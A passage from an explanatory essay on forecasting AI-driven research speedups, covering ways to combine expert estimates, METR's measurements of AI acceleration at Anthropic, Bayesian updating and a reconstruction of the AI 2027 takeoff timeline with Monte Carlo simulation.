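| Average the quantiles | 7.5 | 2.3 to 27 | 3% | 4% |
| Geometric mean of the quantiles | 6 | 2.1 to 17 | 4% | 0.5% |
| Geometric mean of the probabilities | 4.0 | 1.6 to 9.5 | 10% | less than 0.01% |

Averaging the probabilities means asking each expert for the chance of every outcome and taking the mean. B assigns a 14% chance to a speedup above 30 and A assigns almost none, so the result is 7%. This is the right method if one of the experts is probably correct and nobody knows which.

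Averaging the quantiles means averaging the two medians, the two 95th percentiles and so on. The result is a compromise between the experts, with thinner tails than the first method produces. A defect of this method is that the same beliefs give different answers depending on whether they are expressed as waits or speedups. For a base time of 12 years, A's median wait is 4 years and B's is 1 year. The average wait is 2.5 years, which implies a speedup of 4.8, but averaging their median speedups of 3 and 12 gives 7.5.

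Taking the geometric mean of the quantiles avoids that defect because it gives the same answer whether one averages speedups or waits. Kokotajlo and Lifland's log-mean of the five interviews is a geometric mean of the best guesses.

To take the geometric mean of the probabilities, the forecaster multiplies the heights of the two experts' curves at each speedup, takes the square root and rescales the result. A speedup that either expert considers very unlikely stays unlikely in the combined curve, so A's confidence nearly eliminates the high speedups that B takes seriously.

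For research speedups, I think averaging the experts' probabilities is usually best. Experts disagree mainly about how the world works, such as whether a shortage of computing power will hold research back, and taking the geometric mean of their quantiles may give a speedup that neither theory predicts. The geometric mean makes more sense when the experts share a theory and differ only because their guesses are noisy.

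Whatever the method, the combined spread should include both the disagreement between experts and each expert's own doubt. The five interviewees' answers for the shortest period have a σ of about 1.0, or a 90% interval of roughly 0.9 to 27. Kokotajlo and Lifland's interval of 1.25 to 20 is already narrower than that, and including each interviewee's own doubt would make the difference larger. Five answers are too few to estimate a spread accurately, but they give no reason to narrow it.

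With larger groups, a few extreme answers can dominate an average. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences about when AI could do various shares of the tasks that humans are paid for. They asked for the number of years at which participants would be 10%, 50% and 90% confident, then fitted a curve to each person's answers. For AI systems that could together do 90% of these tasks, the 90%-confidence answers averaged 184 years, but their median was 50. Combining the curves by taking the median probability at each date gave 49 years.

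Medians also barely reflect the experts who think a milestone will never arrive. Fifteen of the 164 people who completed the survey gave at least one answer above 5,000 years, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues interpreted as "never" and left out of the numerical analysis. All fifteen did so for the hardest scenarios, in which AI can do 99% of tasks. A forecaster who averaged the probabilities could include these people as a 9% chance that the milestone never arrives. This would move the median date only a little, but the date by which the milestone is 90% likely would be much later. Someone combining speedup estimates should similarly include the experts who say that AI won't help.

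### Lognormal doubling times

Some critics object to the lognormal even when a forecaster fits it correctly. The best-developed criticism concerns doubling times, which are closely related to speedups because a short doubling time means fast progress. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* estimates when the superhuman coder will arrive. One of its methods starts from the point at which AI has mastered the RE-Bench research tasks, then estimates how long it will take to handle real-world work. The model includes a lognormal for what the doubling time of AI's time horizon will be by then, with a 10th percentile of half a month and a 90th percentile of 18 months.

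Peter Johnson, a commenter on the forecast, argues that this distribution is so wide that the uncertainty itself produces the early arrival dates. Its most likely value is about 13 days, its median is 3 months and its mean is 8 months. Its mean doubling time is longer than that of the model's other distribution, but its 10th percentile is one-fifth as long. Widening the distribution therefore made very early dates more likely, even though average progress had slowed.

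Johnson compares the lognormal with an inverse Gaussian, another lopsided distribution that takes only positive values. The inverse Gaussian has a theoretical justification in finance, where Buchen, Partington and colleagues (2017) show that the time an investment takes to double follows this distribution if its returns follow a bell curve. The table compares the lognormal with an inverse Gaussian with the same mean and variance.

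| Doubling time shorter than | Lognormal | Inverse Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 months (3 days) | 0.7% | 0.03% |
| 0.25 months (about a week) | 3.8% | 2.6% |
| 0.5 months | 10% | 12% |
| 3 months | 50% | 59% |

The lognormal gives far more weight than the inverse Gaussian to the most extreme speeds, about 20 times as much for a doubling time under three days. But above roughly ten days, the inverse Gaussian makes fast progress more likely, and its median is about 2 months instead of 3. Replacing the lognormal with the inverse Gaussian would therefore do little to delay the forecast, and could even bring the median date forward.

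The finance result also describes a different kind of uncertainty, in which an investment's returns vary randomly from one period to the next around a known average. In AI forecasting, nobody knows the average. If someone's beliefs about the growth rate are lognormal, their beliefs about the doubling time must be lognormal too, because the doubling time is a constant divided by the growth rate. Johnson at one point withdrew the argument to think about where the uncertainty came from, then concluded that the argument was correct after all. I don't think it works against lognormals in general.

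This is a good argument against this particular lognormal. Johnson would trust the model more, and find a superhuman coder before 2030 more believable, if the forecasters kept the median about where it is and made the fast end much less extreme. They could have caught the problem by checking percentiles that nobody had chosen directly. The 1st percentile is a doubling time of three and a half days, and anyone who finds that absurd should narrow the distribution or give it a minimum, whether or not it is lognormal.

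## Measuring the speedup AI gives today

AI companies already use AI in their research, and several groups have tried to measure how much it helps. Nobody can yet measure the speedup from a superhuman AI researcher, but a good measurement of today's speedup would give forecasters a starting point and let them discard any distribution inconsistent with it. Published estimates range from below 1 to 12, partly because they measure different quantities and partly because some of the methods are poor.

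### Trials with software developers

In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 real tasks from projects they knew well. METR randomly decided whether developers could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, a speedup of 0.84. Afterwards, the developers believed that AI had cut their time by 20%, which would be a speedup of 1.25.

The trial is weak evidence about AI companies in 2026, because it tested early-2025 tools on people who already knew their code very well. The gap between 0.84 and 1.25 is more useful, because it shows that skilled people can be wrong even about whether AI makes them faster. That is a reason to distrust surveys that ask them.

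In February 2026, METR published results from a later trial. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that they show a speedup of 1.04 to 1.2. METR thinks this is too low because people who expected AI to be useful were less likely to take part.

That kind of selection can hide most of the effect. Suppose AI halves the working time of 10 developers and does nothing for another 10, so the true average speedup is 1.33. If nine of the ten who benefit refuse to take part because they would have to do some tasks without AI, the measured speedup is about 1.05. Random assignment can't correct this, because it only balances the tasks of people who have agreed to join.

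Daniel Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound for the speedup in coding and put his own median at 2 in August 2026.

### What Anthropic's staff report

Anthropic asks its own employees how much AI helps them. Their answers for coding rose from a factor of 1.25 to a factor of 4 in seven months, where the 4 is the geometric mean of responses to an April 2026 survey. By October, employees who used the company's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That is double what they had reported a few months earlier with the model Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express.

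These figures are probably too high. The 12 comes from informal polls on Slack, and Infobae reports that METR considered them very weak evidence because people answered with little effort. METR also pointed out that faster individuals don't make the whole company faster by the same factor. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier staff survey for its sample size, coarse answer options and framing of the questions.

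It isn't clear what the April survey measured. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety research group Redwood Research asks what the question was and how long people spent answering it. Redwood wants Anthropic either to explain what it believes about its staff's speedup or to stop publishing such surveys if it doesn't find them informative.

Employees' answers may be more reliable for how fast the speedup is growing than for how large it is. AI's extra contribution, the speedup minus 1, rose from 0.25 to 3 in seven months, doubling about every two months. If employees always overstate that contribution by the same factor, the doubling time is still right. Kokotajlo adjusts the doubling time to about three and a half months because Mythos Preview, the model behind the April answers, was unusually good for its release date. His final estimate is five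 months, partly because Lifland and Greenblatt think growth has been slower.

But the bias may have grown too. Employees who judged accurately when the speedup was 1.25 might now overestimate the speedup from a much better model. If the true speedup in April was 2, AI's contribution grew fourfold instead of 12-fold.

### Putting the estimates in the same unit

Greenblatt privately estimated the speedup of AI research labour at 1.7. This figure covers all the work researchers do, so his estimate for coding alone would presumably be higher. It is one person's judgement, with no published method, but the quantity he estimated is closer to what a forecast needs.

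The next table converts these estimates into speedups of total AI progress. As before, software supplies half of progress, computing power keeps growing as usual, and the exponent p links labour to software progress. The two values of p are Davidson and Houlden's median and the value Kwa uses. The table generously applies the coding speedups from the trial and the April survey to all research work.

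| Source | Increase in labour | Total speedup if p = 0.3 | Total speedup if p = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's later trial, upper result | 1.2 | 1.03 | 1.05 |
| Greenblatt | 1.7 | 1.09 | 1.17 |
| Anthropic staff, April 2026 | 4 | 1.26 | 1.57 |
| Anthropic staff, October 2026 | 12 | 1.55 | 2.5 |

The sources' estimates differ by a factor of ten for labour, but by a factor of less than 2.5 for total progress. Even the employees' most extreme answer implies that AI makes progress at most 2.5 times as fast.

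### Anthropic's own tests

Anthropic's criterion for when AI has changed the pace of its research enough to matter for safety is a sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI. In August 2026, it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

Anthropic was less sure in the private version of its August report. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), that version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true factor above 2 plausible. METR read both versions and calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. An estimate of 1.97 with a wide margin of error gives almost no reason to say "less than 2" instead of "more than 2".

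METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also said that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

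Anthropic still didn't consider the criterion met in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document it published with the model in September. The card's estimate was a speedup of at least 1.5, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The estimate in the card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, was about 1.7.

Anthropic also publishes an R&D Automation Index, which tracks how much of its AI research Claude does at each level of independence. The company reported in September that Claude "leads" 26% of the work under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. It used its own models to rate the work, so rating errors could affect the result.

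Applying Amdahl's law to the 26% gives a speedup of 1 / (1 − 0.26), or 1.35, but that would be right only if the index counted shares of researchers' time, Claude finished its part instantly, and AI gave no help with the other 74%. The last condition is clearly false, because Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting people, with fully autonomous work playing a smaller part. A company could therefore get a large speedup while the share of work that AI leads stayed near zero.

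### METR's assessment

The best evidence about the current speedup is METR's assessment, published on 5 November 2026. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that they held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. They also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and records of computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

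Their main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks on a single scale. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Haiku card's figure is lower because METR could include three newer, unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October.

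thezvi concedes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, with no change in the underlying rate. The unreleased models are therefore important for showing the acceleration, so few people can check the result.

METR's alternative ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later acceleration, or Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do, in which case its own scores could be more reliable.

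METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. AI's share has therefore grown, so an average over the whole year may understate its present effect.

### How 2 becomes 1.7

To measure AI's speedup, a forecaster has to separate AI's contribution from other causes of faster progress. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, other causes account for the remaining 20%. Without AI, progress would now run at 1.2 times the old pace, so AI's speedup is 2 / 1.2, or about 1.67.

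One can also divide the acceleration multiplicatively, which gives 2^0.8, or about 1.74. Both results round to 1.7, the acceleration that Lifland and colleagues attribute to AI.

The estimate of AI's speedup is sensitive to AI's 80% share of the acceleration. METR is more confident that AI caused most of the acceleration than it is in the exact share. AI's speedup would be 1.33 if the share were 50% and 2 if it were 100%. The estimate also depends on the size of the acceleration. If the acceleration is 1.4, the figure from all developers' models, and AI's share is still 80%, AI's speedup is about 1.3.

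The number 1.7 has appeared three times with three meanings. Greenblatt's 1.7 is an increase in labour, and the Haiku card's is an increase in the pace of progress from any cause. Lifland and colleagues' 1.7 is the part of such an increase that comes from AI. They stress that this means far more than making employees 1.7 times as productive. Under the assumptions of the earlier table with p = 0.55, reaching it would take a 2.4-fold speedup of software progress and almost five times as much labour.

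METR's finding could be consistent with Anthropic's September card, because progress can be twice as fast as before while AI's own contribution stays below a factor of 2. Anthropic may therefore not have met a criterion that counts only the speedup caused by AI, but the evidence is too imprecise to be sure. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from the report and Anthropic's safety policy that the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

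### The missing evidence

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could remove anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of what might slow progress. METR kept the right to disclose the removals and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material. It acknowledges that readers have to trust its judgement more than they should on a question this important.

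Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that explaining exactly what drives the speedup would be commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

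His reasons are plausible, but Anthropic also has a stake in how people read the result. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like rapid progress. But regulators may dislike it, and passing its own threshold would draw attention to Anthropic's safety commitments. Because these interests conflict, an outsider can't correct for them by raising or lowering the estimate. It is better to treat METR's conclusion as the judgement of a well-informed team, with a wide margin of error.

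Most of the METR staff on the project believed the figure of 2, but Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions internal disagreement and uncertainty.

### Reasons to doubt the figure

METR had thought a clear acceleration would be surprising, because diminishing returns and reliance on computing power mean that other inputs have to rise a lot first. This is still a good reason for caution. Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year, according to thezvi.

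A change in training methods could also explain the faster progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits several curves to past data and tests how well each one predicts data that wasn't used to fit it. It finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. People invented that method without much help from AI, so it would be a mistake to count its benefits as an AI speedup.

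This explains the acceleration of 2024 and 2025 better than it explains the acceleration METR measured. Companies released their first reasoning models during METR's comparison period, March 2024 to October 2025, so the old pace already includes some of the benefit. But companies may have learned to use the method much better since then, and the 20% METR allows for other causes may be too small.

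METR lists the weaknesses of its report, which uncutnews.ch reprinted in German as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. The report may overstate the acceleration because the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and because Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. It may understate the acceleration because some growth rates have risen further in recent months and the index has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's practical effects.

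Easily checked tasks are probably the most serious problem for a forecast, because companies can train AI on them automatically and AI is therefore likely to improve at them first. If progress on vaguer work, such as choosing a research direction, hasn't doubled, the index overstates the speedup towards a superhuman AI researcher.

### Combining the measurement with an earlier estimate

A forecaster who already had an opinion about the speedup shouldn't discard it when a noisy measurement arrives. If the earlier opinion (the prior) and the measurement are both bell curves in the logarithm of the speedup, there is a simple rule for combining them. Each one gets a weight of 1/σ², called its precision, and the new estimate is the weighted average of the two logarithms:

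ln(new median) = (w₁ ln(prior median) + w₂ ln(measured value)) / (w₁ + w₂)

The new spread is 1/√(w₁ + w₂), so the result is always more certain than either input.

A prior for AI's speedup of total progress with a median of 1.3 and a σ of 0.15 has an 80% interval of 1.07 to 1.58 and gives slightly less than a 4% chance to a speedup of 1.7 or more. A speedup that large would be about as surprising under this prior as it was to Lifland and colleagues. Even their most aggressive August forecast gave it less than a 4% chance in November.

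The measured speedup is 1.7. Its σ has to come from METR's statement that it wouldn't be surprised by an acceleration of 1.3 or 3. METR didn't give a probability for that range, but if we assume it is an 80% interval, then σ = ln(3 / 1.3) / 2.56, or about 0.33. The range describes the whole acceleration, so using the same σ for AI's part is another simplification.

The prior's weight is then 1 / 0.15², or 44, and the measurement's is about 9. The measurement gets 17% of the total weight, so the median rises only from 1.3 to 1.36. The new 80% interval is 1.14 to 1.62.

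Other readings of METR's range give different answers, and so does a less confident prior:

| "1.3 to 3" read as | σ of the measurement | New median, prior σ = 0.15 | New median, prior σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% interval | 0.62 | 1.32 | 1.37 |
| 80% interval | 0.33 | 1.36 | 1.47 |
| 95% interval | 0.21 | 1.42 | 1.55 |

The width of the prior matters about as much as the reading of METR's range. (The wider prior puts almost a fifth of its probability on AI slowing research down, so a more careful calculation would fit the curve to the speedup minus 1.)

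These updates look small compared with the public reaction to the report. They are small because the measurement is imprecise. If the true speedup were 1.3, there would still be about a one in five chance of measuring 1.7 or more. Lifland and colleagues give the measurement far more weight than this rule does, because they keep only the runs of their model that match METR's estimate.

Two good arguments support a larger update. First, METR's conclusion is a judgement that already includes its staff's doubts about a large acceleration, so a sceptic who combines it with a sceptical prior counts some of the same doubts twice. Second, a forecaster whose model gave the observed value a probability below 4% should suspect that the model was wrong and widen the prior before combining it with the evidence.

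Using the benchmark result directly would avoid the double counting, but its 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 understates the uncertainty. The interval covers only the scatter in the data under one method of analysis, and METR's other methods gave results as low as 1.1. The interval implies a σ of 0.16, which is too small and would give the measurement nearly half the weight when combined with the narrow prior.

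Adding the staff surveys as further measurements would also be wrong, because the rule assumes that errors are independent and METR had already considered those surveys when it reached its conclusion.

The same bell curve, based on the measurement alone with the 80% reading, gives about a 30% chance that AI's contribution has passed 2, the threshold in Anthropic's criterion. Including the wider prior lowers the chance to about 8%. Neither probability is enough to say confidently whether the company has met the criterion.

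### From today's speedup to full automation

Even a precise measurement of today's speedup would leave the later speedup very uncertain. Today's speedup depends on both how much extra labour AI supplies and how much that labour helps research, and very different combinations of the two can produce the same speedup.

If AI's speedup of total progress is exactly 1.7, its speedup of software progress is 2.4. The next table shows what these speedups would imply for the earlier scenario with 900 times the labour.

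| Increase in labour today | Value of p that gives 2.4 today | Software speedup with 900 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.80 | 226 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 40 |
| 12 | 0.35 | 11 |

If AI makes Anthropic's employees 12 times as productive, as they report, a large increase in labour has produced only a modest speedup, and further increases won't achieve much. If they exaggerate and the true figure is 5, each unit of extra labour is worth more, and full automation would have almost four times the effect it would have if the figure were 12. Someone who accepts METR's estimate but thinks the staff exaggerate should therefore expect a larger speedup later. The row for a threefold increase is hard to believe because its p exceeds 0.6, the top of Davidson and Houlden's range.

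The table also assumes that p stays the same while labour rises from 12 to 900 times its old level. A shortage of computing power could lower p. METR saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

The kind of help AI gives could also change. According to McCandlish's summary of the report, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, so people still make them. Measurements of AI as an assistant give little information about how good its choices would be if it made them all.

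Today's measurement is most useful for setting the low end of the distribution. A company with fully automated research could still use its AI the way Anthropic uses it now, so its speedup should be at least as large as Anthropic's current one unless experiments have become much harder to run. If software progress is already 2.4 times as fast, Davidson and Houlden's distribution for full automation, which starts at 2, starts too low. But at the bottom of METR's range, the present software speedup is only about 1.5, so a later speedup of 2 remains possible.

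## Carrying the uncertainty through to the date

A forecaster with one distribution for the base time and another for the speedup still has to combine them into a distribution of dates. The simplest case is a constant speedup. Dividing the base time by the speedup means subtracting their logarithms, and if the two quantities are independent, the variances of the logarithms add up. So if both are lognormal, the wait is lognormal too:

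median wait = median base time / median speedup

σ_wait² = σ_base² + σ_speedup²

Kokotajlo and Lifland's base time from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher has a median of 4 years and an 80% interval of 1.5 to 10 years, excluding the chance that there is no gap. Its σ is ln(10 / 1.5) / 2.56, or 0.74. With a median speedup of 5, the median wait is 0.8 years.

| σ of the speedup | 80% interval for the speedup | 80% interval for the wait | Share of the variance due to the speedup |
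|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | exactly 5 | 0.31 to 2.1 years | 0% |
| 0.33 | 3.3 to 7.6 | 0.28 to 2.3 years | 17% |
| 0.95 | 1.5 to 17 | 0.17 to 3.7 years | 62% |

Kokotajlo and Lifland's calculation for the coder implies a spread of 0.33, but they say their real uncertainty is larger. Their survey-based estimate for the superhuman AI researcher has a spread of 0.95.

A σ of 0.33 for the speedup is almost half the base time's 0.74, but it makes the combined σ only about 10% larger. A forecaster who believes the 0.33 estimate can therefore nearly ignore uncertainty about the speedup and work on the base time, while one who believes the 0.95 estimate would learn more by studying the speedup.

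### When hard problems are also hard to speed up

The time a step would take human researchers and the speedup may not be independent. Kokotajlo and Lifland think the step might take human researchers about 2 years if it only needs new training environments, and about 5 if it needs a scientific advance. A superhuman coder would presumably help more with building environments than with the science. If the speedup is 8 in the first case and 3 in the second, the step takes 0.25 years or 1.7 years. With a speedup of 5 in both cases, it would take 0.4 years or 1 year.

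If ρ is the correlation between the logarithms of the base time and the speedup, the general formula is

σ_wait² = σ_base² + σ_speedup² − 2ρ σ_base σ_speedup

When a longer base time goes with a smaller speedup, ρ is negative and the last term widens the result. Here is the effect when the speedup's σ is 0.95:

| ρ | 80% interval for the wait | Chance of waiting more than 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.12 to 5.2 years | 18% |
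| 0 | 0.17 to 3.7 years | 14% |
| +0.5 | 0.26 to 2.4 years | 6% |

The median wait is 0.8 years in every row, so a forecaster who checks only the median won't notice a missing correlation.

The correlation seems more likely to be negative for this step, because the superhuman coder can already code but may lack research skill. It could be positive if the base time is long because the work involves a huge amount of routine coding, which is where AI helps most.

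### A speedup that rises during the work

AI keeps improving between two milestones, so the speedup should rise as well. Let p be the amount of work already done, measured in years of base time. Exponential interpolation raises the speedup by the same percentage for each equal portion of the work, from s₀ at the start to s₁ at the end:

s(p) = s₀ (s₁ / s₀)^(p/B)

A small piece of work dp takes dp / s(p) of calendar time. Adding up the pieces from 0 to B gives the wait:

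T = ∫ dp / s(p) = B (1/s₀ − 1/s₁) / ln(s₁/s₀)

For a base time of 4 years and a speedup that rises from 5 to 25, the wait is 4 × 0.16 / 1.61, or 0.40 years. A constant speedup of about 10 would give the same wait. Using the average of 5 and 25, which is 15, would make the wait too short, because the slower first half of the work takes 69% of the calendar time.

The starting speedup therefore matters more than the final one. Doubling the coder's speedup to 10 cuts the wait from 0.40 to 0.26 years, while doubling the researcher's to 50 cuts it only to 0.31. This helps forecasters because the earlier system is closer to anything they can observe.

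"Exponential" could also mean that the speedup rises by the same percentage each week of calendar time. The formula is then T = B ln(s₁/s₀) / (s₁ − s₀), and the wait is 0.32 years. Readers can tell which version Kokotajlo and Lifland used from their published results, but not from their description.

### The AI 2027 takeoff forecast

Their forecast chains three steps, each with an uncertain base time and fixed speedups at its start and end. The fourth column of the table gives the constant speedup that would produce the same wait, and the fifth gives the median wait from the formula.

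| Step | Base time (80% interval) | Speedup at start and end | Equivalent constant speedup | Median wait, formula | Median wait, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 15% chance of 0; otherwise 4 years (1.5 to 10) | 5 to 25 | 10 | 0.34 years | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 25 to 250 | 64 | 0.30 years | 0.3 years |
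| Superintelligent AI researcher to artificial superintelligence | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 to 2,000 | 594 | 0.16 years | 0.16 years |

The first row includes the 15% chance of no gap, so the overall median is the 41st percentile of the lognormal part, and the overall 90th percentile is its 88th. These come to 0.34 and 0.96 years, compared with the published 0.3 and 0.95. Interpolating by calendar time would put the 90th percentile at 0.77 years, so the simulation must have interpolated by the amount of work done.

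The published interval for the second step is 0.04 to 56 years, but the 56 is probably a misprint for 5.6. A 56-year wait doesn't fit the reconstruction, in which even 380 years of work would take only about 6 years at an equivalent speedup of 64. It also doesn't fit Kokotajlo and Lifland's own 90th percentile for the arrival of the superintelligent AI researcher, which is 2034.

The two long base times come from an assumption about diminishing returns. Kokotajlo and Lifland measure each gap in ability by how much the total stock of past research has to grow to cross it. They estimate that when AI matches a company's median researcher, the stock will equal about 10 years of research at the 2025 pace. To build a superhuman AI researcher, humans would then need about 5 more years of research, which would make the stock 1.5 times as large.

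By definition, the gap to the superintelligent AI researcher is twice as large as the earlier gap, so the stock has to grow by a factor of 1.5 twice more, from 15 to about 34 years' worth. That takes 19 years of extra work. If the earlier gap takes 10 years instead of 5, the stock doubles to 20, then has to double twice more to 80, which takes 60 years of extra work. The 80% interval for the earlier gap is 1 to 25 years, a 25-fold range. The same arithmetic gives an interval of roughly 2.3 to 390 years for the extra work, a range of about 170-fold.

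Kokotajlo and Lifland calculate the last base time the same way, with another uncertain input, the size of the remaining jump. They estimate that this jump is 1.5 times the size of the previous one, with an 80% interval of 0.3 to 7.5 times. The upper end of the resulting base time is a million years, which they think is probably too high, although progress on fixed hardware might slow dramatically before superintelligence.

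The base times are also linked, so a slow first step is a strong sign of a slow second one. The model uses a correlation of 0.8 between the first base time and the earlier gap that determines the second. If the correlation applies to the logarithms and the first base time turns out to be 10 years, the typical second base time rises from 19 to about 190 years, and the second wait rises from about four months to three years.

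If the coder arrives in March 2027, the simulation's median date is November 2027 for the superintelligent AI researcher and April 2028 for artificial superintelligence. Adding the three median waits gives 0.8 years, which would put artificial superintelligence at about January 2028. The simulated median is later because the distributions of the waits have long upper tails, which raise the median of the total wait.

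In the AI 2027 scenario, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, four months before the forecast's median. Lifland said on AXRP that the forecast influenced the spacing of the story's milestones, but making the takeoff twice or half as fast would have required a lot of rewriting. Kokotajlo and Lifland consider the scenario's dates nearly as plausible as their medians, which is reasonable for a forecast this uncertain.

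### Adding the missing uncertainty

Kokotajlo and Lifland left out the uncertainty about the speedups. A simple way to add it is to multiply the speedups of 5 and 25 by the same uncertain factor, with a median of 1. This divides the old wait by that factor, so the variance formula still applies to the lognormal part.

| σ of the shared factor | Median wait | 90th percentile | Chance of more than 1 year | Chance of more than 2 years |
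|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, as published | 0.34 years | 0.96 years | 9% | 1% |
| 0.33 | 0.33 years | 1.04 years | 11% | 2% |
| 0.95 | 0.30 years | 1.7 years | 19% | 8% |

With the widest spread, the 90th percentile for the superhuman AI researcher moves from March to November 2028, while the median falls only slightly. It falls because it is below the middle of the lognormal part, and widening a distribution moves its lower percentiles down.

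Using fixed speedups therefore had little effect on the median date, but it may have greatly understated the chance of a long delay. For someone who wants to know whether there will be two years to prepare after the coder arrives, the difference between a 1% and an 8% chance matters more than a two-week change in the median.

The last row applies the spread estimated for the superhuman AI researcher to the coder as well, which is a strong assumption. If the two speedups instead have independent errors, with a σ of 0.33 for the coder and 0.95 for the researcher, the 90th percentile is only about 1.1 years. But independent draws give the researcher a smaller speedup than the coder in about one run in twenty, which makes no sense for a more capable system. It is better to draw the coder's speedup first and then the factor by which the researcher improves on it.

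### A check from other forecasters

FutureSearch's four forecasters estimated the first wait directly, which provides a partial check. Their median was 0.55 years, with an interval of 0 to 2.1 years. The upper end is more than twice the published 0.95 and also above the 1.7 in the table.

Extra uncertainty alone can't explain this difference. Widening the distribution of speedups around the same median leaves the median wait at about 0.3 years or slightly lower. To get a median of 0.55, the forecasters must have expected smaller speedups or a longer base time. For example, if the speedup stayed at 5 for the whole step, Kokotajlo and Lifland's base time would give a median of 0.68 years and a 90th percentile of 1.9.

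The evidence for the second step is better, because three of the forecasters estimated both the base time and the wait. They put the base time at 11.5 years, with an interval of 1.75 to 27, assuming the superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027. That is much shorter than Kokotajlo and Lifland's 19 years. But they expected a longer wait of 1 year, with an interval of 0.1 to 2.1, instead of 0.3 years.

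Dividing 11.5 years by 1 year gives a speedup of about 12, and dividing the ends of the two intervals gives 13 to 18. The equivalent speedup in the AI 2027 forecast is 64. Dividing medians is a rough method, and three people are a tiny sample, but the pattern suggests that the three forecasters disagreed with Kokotajlo and Lifland mainly about how much AI would help. It is useful to ask for both the base time and the wait, because the waits alone would have suggested that the forecasters thought the research problem was harder, when they thought it was easier.

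### Running the simulation

The formulas above work for one step with convenient distributions. A Monte Carlo simulation can handle almost anything else. For the first step with uncertain speedups, the procedure is as follows:

1. Draw a random number between 0 and 1. If it is below 0.15, there is no gap and the wait is zero.
2. Otherwise, draw a number z from a standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The base time is 4 × e^(0.74z) years.
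3. Draw another number y from the same curve. Multiply the speedups of 5 and 25 by e^(0.95y).
4. Calculate the wait from the interpolation formula.
5. Add the wait to March 2027 and record the date.
6. Repeat this 10,000 times and sort the dates. The 1,000th, 5,000th and 9,000th are the 10th percentile, the median and the 90th percentile.

Suppose z is 0.5 and y is −1 in one run. The base time is 5.8 years, and the speedup rises from 1.9 to 9.7. The wait is therefore about 1.5 years, and the date for this run is September 2028.

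Two inputs will have a correlation of 0.8 if the first uses a random draw z and the second uses 0.8z + 0.6e, where e is an independent draw and both draws have a standard deviation of 1. The 0.6 is √(1 − 0.8²), which keeps the standard deviation of the combined draw at 1.

If no formula exists for the wait, the program can move forward a day at a time. On a day when the speedup is 7, researchers complete seven days of the base time. The program adds these to a running total, updates the speedup and repeats until the total reaches the full base time. This also makes it easy to include events partway through, such as a new data centre or a pause in training.

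For an unconditional forecast, step 5 should use a randomly drawn arrival date for the coder instead of March 2027. If the forecaster thinks an early coder would be followed by faster progress, the program has to draw the date and the speedups together.

The number of runs matters most for the tails. With 10,000 runs, the 90th percentile in this example typically varies by about two weeks by chance. With 100 runs, it could easily be anywhere from 1.2 to 3 years.

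Runs that never reach the milestone must stay in the list, after all the dated ones. If 2,000 of the 10,000 runs never arrive and the forecaster deletes them, the reported median is the 4,000th earliest date instead of the 5,000th, which makes the forecast too early.

### Finding the input that matters most

After the full simulation, a forecaster can hold one input at a fixed value and run it again. The more the interval narrows, the more that input contributed to the spread. In the first step, with a σ of 0.95 for the speedups, the results are:

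| What the forecaster fixes | Median wait | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
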